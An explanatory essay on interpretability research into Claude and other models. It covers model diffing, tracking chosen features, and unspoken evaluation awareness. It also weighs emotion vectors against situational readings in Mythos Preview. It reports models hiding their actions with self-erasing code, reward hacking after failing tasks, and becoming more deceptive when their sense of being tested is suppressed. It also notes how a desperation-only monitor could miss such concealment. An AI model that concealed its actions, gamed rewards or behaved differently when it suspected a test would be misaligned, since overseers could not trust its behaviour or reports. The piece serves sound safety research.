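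A diff also does not show a trait that was already present at the first checkpoint and stayed the same. The activation oracle detected very high rates of unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 during the blackmail test, although the diff showed no comparable rise. Both results can be correct, because awareness that is high at both checkpoints cancels out. Anthropic started the model's post-training partly from reasoning written by earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.6 could have picked up some of their habits before the first checkpoint in the comparison.

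When Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 away from evaluation awareness, misconduct on the blackmail, sabotage and crime tests stayed near zero. In the automated audits, one of the four steering directions moderately increased misconduct, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic used better control directions this time, derived from pairs of sentences with a similar structure but no bearing on alignment, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Anthropic adds that the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, which would also protect it in real use. If so, suppressing that check would make the model look worse than it is in practice.

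### From diffs to chosen concepts

Anthropic had also begun to monitor selected features alongside its diffs. During Opus 4.5's reinforcement learning, it tracked a hand-picked set related to deception, evaluation awareness and similar concerns, and saw no substantial rise in either deception or evaluation awareness. Accounts of white-box work (tests that use a model's internals) on later models concentrate on this approach. *Section 4b*, a summary of that part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated pipeline used in April 2026. The pipeline picked features for concepts such as reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended), deception, evaluation awareness and distress, then checked transcripts from throughout post-training for them. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, adds that the researchers used gradients to identify which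 features mattered causally.

Anthropic applied the same approach to Claude Opus 4.7 later that month. Suppressing the model's internal sense of being tested increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic considered this moderately concerning but not a reason to withhold the model. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, like Opus 4.8, had significant evaluation awareness that it did not always state.

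Monitoring chosen concepts lets researchers track a known concern throughout training without sorting through changes related to colons and code. However, it can't reveal a problem that nobody chose to monitor, whereas diffing can. Anthropic may still be diffing its models despite the shift in emphasis, since a company can run a diff without publishing it.

By November 2026 the company was using a more elaborate procedure. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, an AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for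 Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This score is more useful to a reviewer than a feature's rise in a ranking, because it measures whether a belief affected what the model did. It also allows a comparison between released models. But the share of affected choices doesn't show the direction or size of the change, and cheema criticises the card for offering little or no estimate of either. A model whose awareness made it slightly more formal in 43% of transcripts would be much less worrying than one whose awareness made it give up a harmful plan in 5%. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 at least attempted that estimate. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that the two models also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes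 their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Other developers face the same difficulty. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as already highly aware. OpenAI's best-known diffs, which led to the "toxic persona" feature, were of models that its researchers had deliberately made misaligned. If OpenAI diffed the Astra models on alignment tests, features for fakery might well come near the top too.

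### Emotions or situations in Mythos Preview

Interpretations of the evidence on Mythos Preview also differ over whether it shows a belief about the situation or something more like a motive. Anthropic had studied that model partly with emotion vectors, which are directions derived from stories about people feeling each of 171 emotions. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), the cosmologist Hiranya Peiris sets out two hypotheses that fit the published results.

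On one reading, the model has internal states that work somewhat like emotions and drive its behaviour. A direction for desperation became more active while the model was failing at a task and less active once it found a shortcut, so a developer might prevent reward hacking by keeping the model calm. On the other reading, the model represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone, and then does what usually follows. People describe hopeless situations in terms of despair, so a direction built from stories about despair would pick up part of that representation without causing the behaviour.

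Peiris prefers the second reading because it gives a single explanation for results that look inconsistent on the first. Desperation came before reward hacking, which suggests that negative emotions are dangerous. But in other experiments, directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while negative ones made the model stop and think. Directions for traits such as perfectionism also made it more careful, though perfectionism is not an emotion. In one episode, directions for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented an incorrect proof, which would make sense if those directions tracked the situation of finishing a piece of work.

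These arguments are suggestive, but the hypothesis about situations can fit almost any result, because one can always describe a situation in which people would do what the model did. Peiris makes a similar complaint about the emotional reading, since its proponents can always name another emotion. Strengthening the desperation direction in Sonnet 4.5 increased reward hacking without making the model's writing sound desperate, which Peiris takes as evidence against desperation as the cause. This supporting argument is weak, because a state can affect what a model does without affecting its tone.

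Peiris proposes a test that takes advantage of a gap in the published results. Anthropic had not reported both emotion vectors and sparse autoencoder features for two of the most relevant kinds of episode.

| Episodes | Emotion vectors | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | reported | reported |
| Strategic concealment | not reported | reported |
| Failure at a task, then reward hacking | reported | not reported |

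In the concealment episodes, the model hid what it had done, for example with code that erased itself, while features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Peiris suggests measuring the emotion vectors on the same episodes. If they stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotional directions don't capture what matters for alignment in those episodes, and a monitor that tracks only desperation would miss it. If the two rise and fall together, that supports the emotional reading.

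A complementary test would apply autoencoder features to the failed tasks and track when they become active. If features for reward hacking become active before desperation does, or at the same time, desperation is more likely to be a by-product. Comparing the angles between emotion vectors and autoencoder features would need no new episodes. Anthropic had already found that the emotion vectors closest to a feature for unsafe code were negative and agitated, with a cosine of about 0.13. Nobody had published the same figure for the concealment features.

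The main test would take few resources and could settle whether emotional monitoring is enough. It would not establish the rival hypothesis, though, because flat emotion vectors would not show what the concealment features represent. "Avoiding suspicion" might describe the model's circumstances, a plan, or an aim, and Peiris accepts that identifying the right description would take interventions. All these episodes also come from one model, so they can't show that training changed its values. Showing that would require putting an earlier checkpoint in the same situation, making sure it understood the situation in the same way, and seeing whether it also chose to hide what it had done.
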